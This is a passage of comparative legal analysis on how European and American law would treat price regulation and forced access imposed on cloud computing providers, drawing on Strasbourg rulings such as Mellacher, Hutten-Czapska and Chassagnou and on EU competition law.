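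European judges have not set the floor on regulated prices much higher. In *Mellacher v. Austria* (1989), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a law that cut one tenant's rent by more than 80 per cent. But in *Hutten-Czapska v. Poland* (2006), it found a violation because controlled rents did not cover the cost of maintaining the buildings and landlords had little freedom to end the leases. A cloud provider that can stop renting out its machines would have a weaker claim than those landlords. As in American law, its claim would be stronger if the state also ordered it to keep serving customers.

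The positions are nearly reversed for forced access, where American owners have more protection. American competition law seldom makes a company deal with its rivals, while the EU can require access from a dominant open platform under *Android Auto* and from a gatekeeper by legislation. An American owner is also better protected if a law lets outsiders physically occupy its property, because the government must then pay. In Europe the same intrusion would usually count as a control on use, which a government may impose without full payment if it strikes a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's rights.

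That balance can also favour the owner. In *Chassagnou v. France* (1999), the Strasbourg court held that requiring small landowners who opposed hunting to let hunters onto their land placed a disproportionate burden on them. An American court that found a taking would normally have let the hunters stay and ordered the state to compensate the landowners.
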